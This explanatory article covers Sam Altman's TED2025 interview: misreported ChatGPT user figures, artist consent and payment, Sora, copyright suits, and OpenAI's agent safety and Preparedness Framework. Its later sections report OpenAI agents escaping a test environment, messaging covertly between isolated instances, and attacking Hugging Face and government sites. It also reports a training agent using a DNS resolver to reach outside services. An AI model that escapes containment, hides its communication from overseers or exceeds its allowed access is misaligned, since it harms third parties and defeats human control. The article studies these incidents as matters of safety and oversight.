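# Chris Anderson's interview with Sam Altman at TED2025

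## The interview and the disputed user figure

TED is an American nonprofit that holds an annual conference of short talks on technology, science and culture and publishes the recordings free online. On 11 April 2025, the last day of that year's conference in Vancouver, TED's head, Chris Anderson, interviewed Sam Altman on stage. Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. TED's recording, *OpenAI's Sam Altman talks ChatGPT, AI agents and superintelligence* (2025), runs for 47 minutes and 29 seconds, which is long for TED. TED's *Artificial intelligence* playlist also includes a 15-minute talk by Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry whose argument Anderson put to Altman towards the end of the interview.

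Altman dropped out of Stanford University at 19 and founded the social networking service Loopt, according to the biography in TED Radio Hour's *What OpenAI's Sam Altman thinks of AI disaster scenarios* (2025). He later became president of Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, before leading OpenAI. Anderson has run TED since the early 2000s and had interviewed Altman once before, in TED's podcast episode *The race to build AI that benefits humanity with Sam Altman* (2021), a year and a half before ChatGPT's release.

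Anderson opened with things he had made using OpenAI's products: a picture of Altman on the TED stage, a diagram of the difference between intelligence and consciousness, and Charlie Brown imagining himself as an AI. The last of these led to the question of artists' consent and payment. The two men then discussed DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose cheap and capable model had unsettled its American rivals that winter, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run (Altman called them "open source"). They went on to ChatGPT's growth, its new ability to remember a user's past conversations, and AI in science and programming.

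Anderson then turned to danger, asking about the scariest thing Altman had seen, the people who had left OpenAI's safety team, the meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI able to do most intellectual work a person can do), and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Next he asked who had given Altman the moral authority for this work, and showed the ring of power from *The Lord of the Rings*. They ended by discussing Altman's newborn son, whether AI companies could agree to slow down, and the world the boy will grow up in.

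OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and in April 2025 a nonprofit still controlled the company that sold ChatGPT. Eleven days before the interview, OpenAI announced in *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) that it was raising $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. Fortune (2025), citing the research firm PitchBook, called this the largest funding round ever and noted that investors had valued OpenAI at $157 billion the previous October. McKay's *OpenAI Secures Record $40 Billion in Funding, Reaching $300 Billion Valuation* reported that most of the money came from the Japanese group SoftBank, and that $30 billion of it depended on OpenAI converting to a for-profit company by the end of 2025. OpenAI had also released a new image generator on 25 March, and people were flooding social media with pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. On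 31 March a million people signed up for ChatGPT within an hour, Fortune (2025) reported, whereas its first million in 2022 had taken five days.

### The exchange about growth

OpenAI's user growth came up after a discussion of its shortage of computing power. Anderson had asked whether DeepSeek, which had allegedly spent far less than OpenAI, threatened the strategy of investing tens of billions of dollars to stay ahead. Altman replied that all day long he called people and begged them for their GPUs, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. "We are so incredibly constrained," he said, and added that DeepSeek's launch did not seem to have affected OpenAI's growth. Anderson then asked about that growth and mentioned that Altman had given him "a shocking number backstage".

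Altman did not repeat the number. He said that he had never seen growth like ChatGPT's in any company and that his teams were exhausted. Anderson asked outright how many users ChatGPT had. "I think the last time we said was 500 ..." Altman answered, adding that the number was growing very rapidly. A weekly active user is someone who uses a service at least once in a week. OpenAI had published the 500 million figure with its funding announcement on 31 March.

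Anderson then returned to the figure Altman had given him backstage. In the fullest transcript, Coconote's *AI Future and Ethics*, he recalls Altman telling him that something had "doubled in just a few weeks", then adds "in terms of compute or in terms of" before Altman interrupts. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. "I said that privately, but I guess," Altman replied, without finishing the sentence. Anderson said that he had misremembered, apologised and offered to edit the moment out. The audience laughed. Altman said only that it was growing very fast.

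Little in those few seconds is certain. Neither man said what had doubled. In a second transcript, published by the Singju Post, Anderson says "we doubled" and finishes with "in terms of computer", presumably a mishearing of "compute". The raw captions of the video, TED's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Talks the Future of AI, Safety and Power* (2025), have "comput". The three versions differ on small words and even on who said that no one present would tweet it, but all include some form of "compute", and in none does Anderson mention users in that sentence. Altman's reply concedes that he had told Anderson something in private, but it does not confirm that anything had doubled, let alone users. Anderson's apology adds to the uncertainty, since he may have misremembered either the number or whether it was confidential.

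The second famous figure came much later, when Anderson asked how many people had left OpenAI's safety team, and why. Altman did not know the exact number. He defended the company's safety record and said that "something like 10 percent of the world uses our systems now a lot". He did not specify ChatGPT or weekly use.

### How the press reached 800 million and a billion

Reporters calculated the number of users in two ways. One was to take a tenth of the world's roughly 8 billion people, or 800 million, which treats a loose remark about a share of humanity as a count of weekly users. The other was to double 500 million to get a billion, which assumes that the number of users had doubled, rather than something else.

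The figure of one billion users appeared in Forbes the next day. The headline of Paris (2025), *ChatGPT Hits 1 Billion Users?*, presented the figure as a question but attributed the words "Doubled in Just Weeks" to OpenAI's chief executive. Anderson, not Altman, had said that or something close to it. The body of the article, in a copy that a blog carries and may have reworded, also says Altman disclosed that the user base had doubled. It joins "It's growing very fast" to the line about 10 percent in a single quotation, separated by an ellipsis. On stage, the conversation between those two remarks covered the memory feature, the film *Her*, superconductors, programming and the departures from the safety team.

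TechSpot (2025) printed both totals in one article without explaining the difference. It first put weekly users at or very near a billion, then a few paragraphs later converted the 10 percent to 800 million. It also ended its quotation of Anderson's question at "a few weeks", which left out his mention of compute.

Nolan (2025) handled the exchange more carefully in the Fortune article *Sam Altman says ‘10% of the world now uses our systems’*. Nolan wrote that Altman had "suggested" a doubling and appeared to have disclosed it by accident, and noted that OpenAI had not immediately answered a request for confirmation. Nolan also gave earlier counts for comparison: 300 million weekly users in December 2024 and 400 million in February 2025. However, Nolan wrote that Anderson had spoken of the company's "user base", which he had not, and put the total at approximately 800 million.

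The technology news site VentureBeat (2025) reported the figure without the hedges. Its first sentence said that Altman "revealed" that OpenAI had grown to 800 million weekly active users, and it described the growth rates as "unbelievable", in quotation marks. Altman used that word on stage to describe the "exponential curve" of AI progress, not in the exchange about ChatGPT's users.

Each later report departed a little further from what was said on stage. The headline of Gülen's *ChatGPT just hit 1 billion users and melted its own servers* (2025) was contradicted by the article's first sentence, which described ChatGPT as only "nearing" a billion. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* (2025) took its quotations from Seeking Alpha, a site for investors, and ran them under a headline of roughly 800 million users. In India, The Federal's *10 per cent of the world now uses ChatGPT, claims Sam Altman* repeated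 the Forbes account, with ChatGPT alone in place of the "systems" in Altman's sentence. By 15 April, the reported time for users to double had also shrunk from a few weeks to "just a week", in Storyboard18's *Sam Altman calls on engineers to join OpenAI as ChatGPT usage surges* (2025).

### The readings against OpenAI's own counts

OpenAI publishes its user numbers often enough to check Altman's claim of a doubling. Between February and the end of March 2025, ChatGPT's weekly users rose by a quarter, from 400 million to 500 million. If the doubling had ended at 500 million, ChatGPT would have had about 250 million weekly users a few weeks earlier, fewer than in December. If it had started from 500 million, ChatGPT would have had a billion in April. But when OpenAI presented a large study of ChatGPT's use in September 2025, it reported 700 million weekly users. The billion figure would therefore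 require an unnoticed loss of close to a third of weekly users over the summer.

The same count also rules out 800 million as a figure for April, though by a smaller margin. Altman announced that number in October 2025 at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference. Growth was very fast, but doubling from 400 million in February took about eight months, not a few weeks. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, describes a similar rise, from under 400 million in January 2025 to nearly 800 million.

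ChatGPT was still short of a billion weekly users in February 2026, ten months after the headlines. OpenAI reported about 900 million that month, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's app reached a billion users in May 2026, but eWeek's *ChatGPT Hits 1 Billion App Users As AI Trust Concerns Persist* explains that this figure counts people who open the app in a month rather than a week, and leaves out those who use only the website. The same article cites a weekly count from OpenAI of more than 900 million.

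Altman's 10 percent figure was high for April 2025, but not absurdly so. Five hundred million people are about 6 percent of 8 billion. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study OpenAI presented that September, found that around 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted the chatbot by July. If 700 million weekly users correspond to about 10 percent of adults, 500 million correspond to about 7 percent. Altman may have meant adults and rounded up. He may also have included people who used ChatGPT less than once a week, or who used OpenAI's models through other companies' products. His remark is too vague to settle which, so it cannot support an exact total like 800 million weekly users.

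The remaining possibility is compute. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, concluded that Altman's private number referred to computing power, not the number of users. Anderson's half-finished question and the complaint about GPUs a minute earlier both support this reading. Compute could also easily have doubled. Total compute is the number of users multiplied by their average use, so if users rise by a quarter, as they did between February and the end of March, the total doubles once average use rises by 60 percent. Making a picture generally takes far more processing than writing a few lines of text, and many people were turning their family photographs into cartoons in those weeks. Storyboard18 reported that within days of the interview Altman was also appealing on X for engineers who could build and run very large computing systems.

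Compute is the most likely reading, but it is not proven. Anderson offered it as one of two possibilities and never got to the second, which could have been users, sign-ups or the number of images. Altman knows the answer but did not give it on stage. The dated counts do rule out a doubling of weekly users, which is the version most readers saw.

### What else the press reported

Almost all the coverage led with user growth. Forbes, Fortune, PYMNTS and Dataconomy, the site that ran Gülen's article, all mentioned users in their headlines, and TechSpot and VentureBeat opened with them. Several also reported Altman's idea of paying artists whose styles ChatGPT imitates. Nolan's article in Fortune went further than most, describing a "pointed and occasionally tense conversation" about safety, transparency and corporate accountability and discussing the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI.

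Investing.com gave more space to the harder questions. Its report, which the blog Awesome Capital (2025) copied, covered privacy worries about an assistant that offers help unasked, Altman's retreat from his 2023 proposal to license large AI models, and his promise of a powerful open-weight model. The quotations are loose, at least in the blog's copy. In it, Altman calls licensing "not the right framework", but on stage he said, more tentatively, that he did not think it was "quite the right policy proposal". The report also credits DeepSeek with influencing OpenAI's turn to open models. In the interview, Anderson brought up DeepSeek, and Altman played down its effect.

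VentureBeat's coverage was the broadest, and it judged the interview the "most uncomfortable — and important". Its long report covers agents, the definition of AGI, looser rules for the image generator and Altman's preference for asking hundreds of millions of users what they want over "small elite summits". The report is also careless. It attributes to Altman both the remark "You're the same person" and the reply that he is sure he is not, but in Coconote's transcript Anderson makes the first remark and Altman only replies. It also says that Altman described OpenAI's GPUs as "melting" during the interview, a word he had used elsewhere about the image craze but did not use with Anderson. Finally, it cites a CNBC report that OpenAI was considering its own social network and writes that Altman neither confirmed nor denied this at TED, which is strictly true, but nobody asked him about it there.

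In December 2025, TED Radio Hour used the interview in a segment on Altman's view of AI disasters and his reasons for thinking the rewards outweigh the risks.

Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of OpenAI, liked the interview. In the summary line of his post, which Bored Reading reproduces, he ranked "Altman's very good TED Interview" among the week's three big news items about the company. He complained that other coverage had sidestepped what he considered a key series of moments, which began when Anderson showed the ring of power and asked whether Altman felt its pull. That criticism is fair to most of the reports, which were about users and artists, but not to VentureBeat, which gave the accusation of corruption its own heading and named Elon Musk as the source. However, VentureBeat left out the reply that had struck Mowshowitz most, in which Altman challenged Anderson to name something he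 had done that showed corruption. The site instead printed Altman's statement of OpenAI's goals, which he had made before the ring appeared on the screen.

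## Consent and payment for creators

The picture of the *Peanuts* character Charlie Brown led to the first argument of the interview. Anderson found the character's thoughts about being an AI profound. Altman said there was no way to know whether the model was "thinking that" or had seen the same idea many times in its training data. Anderson replied that at first glance the picture looked like "IP theft" (theft of intellectual property), and asked whether OpenAI had a deal with the *Peanuts* estate.

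The audience applauded. Coconote prints the reply, "You can clap about that all you want, enjoy," without a speaker's name, but The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI’s Sam Altman on the future of AI* attributes it to Altman. He never answered the question about a deal. He said that OpenAI wanted to build tools that lift up human creativity, and that the economics of creative work probably needed "some sort of new model." He said copying someone's work was clearly unacceptable, but asked how much inspiration a person could take. He imagined a user who wants art in the style of seven people who have all consented, and asked how anyone would divide the money between them.

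The remark about clapping annoyed people more than the rest of Altman's answer. In *Sam Altman’s attitude problem*, Gary Marcus recalled testifying beside Altman in the US Senate in May 2023, when Altman said that "creators deserve control over how their creations are used". Marcus wrote that at TED, Altman took no responsibility for what looked like an obvious infringement. The contrast with 2023 is fair in the case of *Peanuts*, but a few minutes later Altman favoured letting artists decide whether to take part in a payment scheme.

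### What Cadwalladr objected to

Anderson said an even bigger question was what to do about people who had not consented. His example was Carole Cadwalladr, the British journalist who exposed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used data harvested from Facebook. She had spoken at the conference on 8 April, three days before Altman. At the end of her talk, *This Is What a Digital Coup Looks Like* (2025), she showed a TED talk that ChatGPT had written in her style. Anderson told Altman that it was not quite as good as her own talk but pretty impressive, and that she had not consented to it.

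Her complaint went further than Anderson's summary. In the transcript she published with *Speaking truth to tech gods* (2025), she calls the imitation "creepily plausible", then says that "ChatGPT has been trained on my IP, my labor, my personal data" and that she did not consent. Her objection to the training would apply even if nobody had ever asked ChatGPT to imitate her. She also attacked the Guardian, where she had worked for 20 years, for signing a syndication deal with OpenAI, and said that she herself still did not consent.

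TechCentral.ie's *Journalist sues OpenAI over misuse of work, personal data* (2025) reported that Cadwalladr had announced on stage that she was suing Altman. That looks like a mistake. In the transcript, she says she is going to "turn to Sam Altman" and tell him that the text does not belong to him. The only case of her own that she mentions is the libel suit over her 2019 TED talk, which she was taking to the European Court of Human Rights. The article also wrongly puts her talk a day before Altman's. It quotes her telling people not to "issue" cookies, when she had told them not to accept them, so its quotations may have been translated into another language and back. She used the phrase "turn to Sam Altman" again when she retold the story in June in Democracy Now!'s *These Companies Are Not Your Friend* (2025), where she mentioned the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI but none of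 her own.

### The living-artist rule

Altman answered the Cadwalladr question by describing OpenAI's image generator. He said that if a user asked for the style of a living artist, "it won't do that", but it would imitate a "vibe", a studio or an art movement. This was an odd answer because Cadwalladr's example was text, which ChatGPT had produced without refusing. On Democracy Now!, the presenter Nermeen Shaikh said that ChatGPT had also just imitated several of her favourite authors.

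Altman's description was accurate for images. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the document on the image generator's risks and safeguards, says the model can imitate some artists when a prompt includes their names. OpenAI therefore took a "conservative approach" and made the model refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist. The four-sentence passage gives no figures for how often the refusal works and does not mention studios.

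In a separate statement, which Mashable (2025) published, OpenAI said "we do permit broader studio styles". That is why ChatGPT allowed the Studio Ghibli pictures. The style people wanted is largely that of Ghibli's founder, Hayao Miyazaki, a living artist who was then 84. ChatGPT refused when Mashable asked for a picture in Miyazaki's style, but a user could get much the same picture by naming the studio instead.

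In practice, the boundary was less clear. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* describes tests in which some Ghibli requests produced copyright warnings and others produced images. The Decoder suspected the warnings were a quirk of the language model rather than a deliberate restriction. eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* interprets the system card as ending the trend, but Altman's account at TED contradicts this.

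Users could also avoid the rule by leaving names out. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 4o image generation Hitting the "content policies" restrictions on literally EVERYTHING*, one case involved a request for a picture in the style of the photographer Alex Webb. The advice was to drop Webb's name and describe the look with adjectives and photographic terms. So the rule mostly restricted names and did much less to protect styles. It also didn't cover the picture of Charlie Brown that had started the argument, because Charlie Brown is a character rather than a style, and Charles Schulz, who drew *Peanuts*, died in 2000.

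The copyright lawyer Josh Weigensberg says in *Inside the history of ChatGPT’s viral Studio Ghibli-style images* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) that style itself is generally not copyrightable. But he adds that people often say "style" when they mean specific elements of a work, and that an AI picture might share such elements with a frame from *Spirited Away*. He treats whether OpenAI had a licence to train on Ghibli's films as a separate question, which OpenAI did not answer when asked. Reports about the craze also repeated Miyazaki's description of AI animation as "an insult to life itself". He said this in 2016 about a demonstration of a writhing body dragging itself along by its head, so it is weak evidence of his view of the Ghibli-style pictures, though he did add that he would never want to use the technology in his work.

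### Training, style and names

Anderson and Altman were talking about several kinds of consent at once, and some of their disagreement comes from this.

Consent to training concerns what OpenAI does before any user types a prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation* credits the model's skill to training on images "reflecting a vast variety of image styles". An artist who objects to this wants their work left out of the training data, and blocking the artist's name later does not achieve that.

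Consent to imitation concerns what a model produces. A model can closely imitate an artist's style without anyone typing the artist's name, as the advice about Webb shows, and copyright law often gives the artist no right to prevent it.

Consent to the use of a creator's name concerns prompts, where users include the name to specify a style. The name may also help to sell the product. The artist Karla Ortiz, who is suing other makers of image generators, told O'Brien and Parvini that OpenAI was using Ghibli's "branding, their name, their work, their reputation" to promote itself.

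Cadwalladr was objecting mainly to training, but Altman replied with a rule about names. Anderson's proposal also concerned names. He suggested that if a prompt named a person and the model used that person's work, the person "should get something for that". He thought OpenAI could work out what share of a subscription went towards each answer and pay out part of that share.

Altman said that this would be hard, and compared the model to a musician who has listened to songs since childhood and then writes a new one. The musician could hardly say how much of it came from a song heard at age 11. This is a reasonable objection to paying everyone whose work went into training, since a model blends a vast number of influences. But it does not answer Anderson, who pointed out that he was asking only about prompts that name someone. The comparison also assumes that training a commercial model is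 like a child listening to music, which is much of the dispute in the copyright cases. Altman then became more receptive, saying it would be "cool" to find an arrangement in which a user asks for an artist's style, the artist has opted in, and "there's a revenue model there". He called it "a good thing to explore".

Altman's version was narrower than Anderson's. Anderson had suggested paying anyone whose name was used, which could mean payment without permission. Under Altman's version, artists who did not opt in would get no money, and the tool would presumably keep refusing requests for their styles. Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI #13* that Altman repeatedly refused to give a straight answer on consent and compensation. That is true of his responses about *Peanuts* and training. He did eventually answer about prompts that name an artist, though he committed OpenAI to nothing.

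### What a payment scheme could calculate

To illustrate Anderson's idea with invented numbers, suppose a user pays $20 a month and sends 200 prompts, 10 of which name an artist who has opted in. If every prompt counts equally, each accounts for 10 cents of the subscription, so the 10 that name the artist account for $1. If the artist's agreed share is 30 percent, the artist earns 30 cents that month. OpenAI would need only a list of participating artists and a count of prompts.

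But the result depends heavily on the counting rule. Suppose the 10 named prompts are for pictures, the other 190 are for text, and a picture uses 20 times as much computing power as a text answer. If OpenAI divided the subscription by computing power instead, the pictures would account for 200 of 390 units, or about $10.26 of the $20. The artist's 30 percent would then be about $3.08, roughly ten times as much for the same pictures. Neither rule is the correct one, so OpenAI and the artists would have to negotiate, as they would over how to split the money when a prompt names seven people.

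The count cannot show how much the artist contributed to the other 190 answers. If the artist's pictures were in the training data, they may have had a small effect on many of those answers, and so may the work of millions of other people. Counting names therefore leaves Altman's musician problem unsolved. The count also cannot show how much of a picture's value came from the artist and how much from the user's idea or the model.

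VentureBeat made the scheme sound much further along than it was. It called the idea one of the interview's "most concrete policy announcements" and reported that OpenAI "is working on a system" to compensate artists. Altman had mentioned no project, date or rate. The site also wrote that the image generator refused to imitate living artists "without consent", which implies that artists could lift the block by consenting. Altman described no way to do this and mentioned opting in only as part of a future model.

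### Sora and the Disney agreement

OpenAI took the opposite approach with Sora 2, a new version of its video generator. It released Sora 2 at the end of September 2025, along with a social media app for sharing the videos. At launch, users could generate well-known characters unless the owners opted out. According to Cartoon Brew, talent agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out, and lawyers predicted lawsuits if the policy didn't change. TheWrap reported that the Motion Picture Association and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also objected.

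Altman changed course within days. In *Sora update #1*, posted on 3 October, he promised rights holders "more granular control" over their characters, closer to the opt-in rule that Sora already used for people's likenesses and including the ability to forbid a character's use altogether. He also wrote that OpenAI would try sharing some video revenue with rights holders who wanted users to generate their characters. He expected the details to take "some trial and error" but planned to start "very soon". OpenAI would later apply what it learned across its products.

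The Sora promise was the closest OpenAI came to the idea from TED, but it was for the owners of characters, who are often large companies with copyrights they can enforce. At TED, Altman and Anderson had talked about artists and their styles. An illustrator with a recognisable style and no famous characters had little to gain from the promise.

The main deal that followed was with Disney (2025), which announced on 11 December 2025 that Sora users would be able to make short videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars. Disney would also invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a set price. The three-year agreement did not cover actors' likenesses or voices, according to Bloomberg's *Disney Licenses Characters to OpenAI, Takes $1 Billion Stake* (2025). Bloomberg later reported, in *OpenAI Discontinues Support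 for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026), that the deal was entirely in warrants, with no cash licence fee. On that account, Disney's reward depended on OpenAI's share price, whereas Anderson's payment per prompt would have tied it to how often people generated Disney's characters.

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and it and Disney wound down their partnership, which City AM's *OpenAI shuts Sora and drops Disney deal in AI reset* described as apparently over "before it properly began". US downloads of the app had fallen by 32 percent in December and another 45 percent in January, according to figures in Campaign Asia's *OpenAI shuts down Sora, billion-dollar Disney deal comes to an end* (2026). OpenAI also needed the computing power more urgently elsewhere, according to an internal memo cited in The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership*. Copyright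 does not seem to have been the main reason for the closure. The app and website closed on 26 April, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, less than seven months after Altman had promised to share revenue "very soon".

Since the interview, no payment to an individual artist for the use of their name or style has become public, and neither has a working opt-in scheme. The end of Sora only partly explains this, because OpenAI kept making image generators. It released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in the same month the Sora app closed, according to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026).

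### The copyright cases

Altman said that society had "sorted that out before with copyright law" and fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. In Coconote's version of the interview, he adds that AI will need a new model, but the Singju Post's version omits that sentence. OpenAI and the people suing it had not resolved their dispute over training.

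The New York Times sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and gave examples of ChatGPT reproducing passages almost word for word. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI called this a "rare bug" and suggested that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts. The parties were still fighting over evidence in November 2025, when the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI protested in a letter quoted by Willison (2025) that this set "a dangerous precedent". According to OpenAI, the Times had at first asked for 1.4 billion conversations.

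After discovering that OpenAI had scraped its pages, the British parenting site Mumsnet began what Prospect's *Justine Roberts* (2024) called the first British legal action against the company. *OpenAI's Damning Year Of Legal Battles Exposes Cost Of Moving Fast* (Malik, 2026) reports that by March 2026 a group of writers, including *Bad Blood*'s author, had also sued OpenAI and other chatbot makers. The Times and Mumsnet cases are about OpenAI taking and using existing work, which was Cadwalladr's complaint. A win in either case would not by itself give an illustrator any right to payment when a user types the illustrator's name.

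## AI agents, safety checks and the pace of development

Anderson told Altman that ChatGPT already felt like a general intelligence, since he could ask it about anything and get an intelligent answer, and asked why that wasn't AGI. Altman replied that ChatGPT was still "embarrassingly bad" at many things, and that fixing those would not be enough. He said it could not keep learning, improve at something it did badly, or discover new science. It also could not do a whole job at a computer, which might mean clicking around the internet, calling someone and looking through the user's files. Altman said he might accept the ability to do such a job as a definition of AGI, even in a system that could not learn.

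Anderson asked whether OpenAI had its own clear definition of AGI. Altman joked that 10 OpenAI researchers would give 14 definitions. Anderson found this worrying because the company's mission had been to reach AGI first and safely. Altman answered that models would keep improving, with no single moment when AGI arrived. Different people would call them AGI at different points, he said, and what mattered was keeping them safe at every step, including after they had surpassed human ability.

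Altman did not mention that OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The wording leaves a lot open, and money has depended on it. Under terms that OpenAI and Microsoft published in October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights could end once an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. So Anderson had reason to worry about the vagueness. On safety, though, Altman's answer is better, because a model that can break into computers is dangerous whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

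One of the gaps he listed has since closed. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026), in November 2026 OpenAI gave the example of 10,000 agents working together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

### Operator and the harms a customer notices

Anderson had tried Operator, the agent OpenAI released in January 2025, by asking it to book a restaurant. He thought it was "kind of incredible", but stopped when it prompted him for his credit card. Operator used screenshots of a web browser to work out where to click or type, and handed control back to the user for steps such as entering a password. It fell well short of Altman's test of doing a job. OpenAI reported that the underlying model completed 38 percent of the ordinary computer tasks in OSWorld, compared with 72 percent for people.

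Anderson then brought up Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and had spoken at the same conference. He summarised Bengio's warning that everything could go wrong once people gave AI the power to act on the internet. He asked how OpenAI could release agents and still keep them from going too far.

Altman first said that anyone who disliked agents could call the restaurant instead. He remembered refusing to type his card number into a website because his parents had told him someone would read it, and said people relaxed once companies built anti-fraud systems. Anderson objected that somebody else might still tell an agent to rewrite the internet. Altman agreed that agents would be clicking around whether or not everyone was comfortable with them, and called this the most "consequential safety challenge" OpenAI had faced.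 He argued that safety and capability were becoming the same thing and that "a good product is a safe product", since nobody would use an agent that might empty their bank account or delete their data.

That is true of an emptied bank account, because the customer notices and blames OpenAI. It is less true of a quiet leak of the customer's data, and it is not true when an agent harms someone other than its user, because OpenAI does not stand to lose that person as a customer. In the credit card comparison, by contrast, American law limits what a cardholder loses to fraud, so banks and shops bear most of the cost and have good reason to prevent it.

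Anderson's next example was even harder for Altman's argument. He imagined a user telling an agent to spread the idea that some group of people was evil, and the agent deciding it had to copy itself everywhere to do so. This user wants the harm, so they would consider an agent that refuses a worse product. The copying is a separate danger because nobody asked for it, and the agent does it only as a step towards finishing the task.

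In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents did something similar. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of them escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, and hundreds took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that they got out through an internal service for fetching software packages, which they also used as a message board between agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. OpenAI wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The company later disclosed dozens of other unauthorised actions, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. Commercial pressure to make a trustworthy product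 could have done little to prevent the attack, since the agents were not yet a product and Hugging Face was not their user.

### The safety record and the people who left

Altman gave no figure for the departures from OpenAI's safety team and explained them only by saying that people had "different views" about AI safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who had worked on governance at OpenAI, had told Fortune in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety had left. Jan Leike, who had led the team responsible for controlling future superhuman systems, had resigned in May 2024 and publicly given a reason, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

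Altman pointed to OpenAI's track record. "Track record isn't the issue in a way," Anderson said, and Altman answered, "No, it kind of is." Anderson explained that with a technology growing exponentially more powerful, the important thing was being able to "shut things down quickly" when a danger was seen.

A clean record is some evidence of safety, but weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose a company has made 20 major releases without a catastrophe, and each had the same independent risk of causing one. Even a 14 percent risk per release would produce such a run about one time in 20, so one cannot confidently rule out a risk almost that high. This calculation also favors Altman by assuming that the risk stays constant, whereas Anderson argued that it rises.

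Altman's fuller answer was iterative deployment, meaning that OpenAI releases systems step by step and learns from their use while the stakes are still low. He added that agents would bring "a whole big category of new things" to learn. The method has worked as he described. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited use by OpenAI's own staff had exposed failures in a long-running model that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and concluded that the experience supported iterative deployment. It published this on 20 July 2026. By Kahn's account, OpenAI discovered that same day that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, which was not the kind of small early failure the method depends on.

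Looking for dangerous abilities in a model also takes time. In the week of the interview, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that staff and outside testers now had days to examine new models, down from months. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient, and that it still tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation can speed up known tests, but OpenAI's reply does not address abilities that nobody yet knows to test for, as in the GPT-4 example. Anderson did not raise the report on stage.

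### The Preparedness Framework

When Anderson asked what red lines OpenAI had drawn, Altman twice referred him to the Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it must do about them. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023, as it noted in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). That version graded models' risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower.

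Altman told Anderson that OpenAI would "update that over time", and the company published a revised *Preparedness Framework* four days later, on 15 April 2025. The revision kept only two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

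OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, which was relevant to Anderson's example of an agent that spreads hatred and copies itself. It moved a model's ability to copy and sustain itself, previously part of autonomy, to a list of research subjects, which have no such thresholds. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it had no good measure of self-copying yet, but the revision left Anderson's scenario less clearly covered by a red line than when he described it.

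Another change, which drew more attention at the time, made OpenAI's safety rules depend partly on how careful its competitors were. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab releases high-risk AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI had written that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to keep its safeguards at "a level more protective" and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly.

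On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical threshold. Given the right tools, Astra could find new security flaws by itself and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets. The policy for such a model was to "halt further development" until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

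In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. Other training of Astra continued under stricter isolation and monitoring. This satisfied the policy only if the new safeguards were good enough, which OpenAI judged for itself. The framework is voluntary, although Fortune noted that the EU's AI Act requires leading developers to have a policy of this kind. OpenAI has since published a separate document for European and Californian law, still based on the Preparedness Framework.

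### How quickly OpenAI can stop a model

The clearest test of Anderson's question about shutting things down quickly came on 20 September 2026, when OpenAI was training an agent to search for information using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. The agent found that it could still reach a DNS resolver, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

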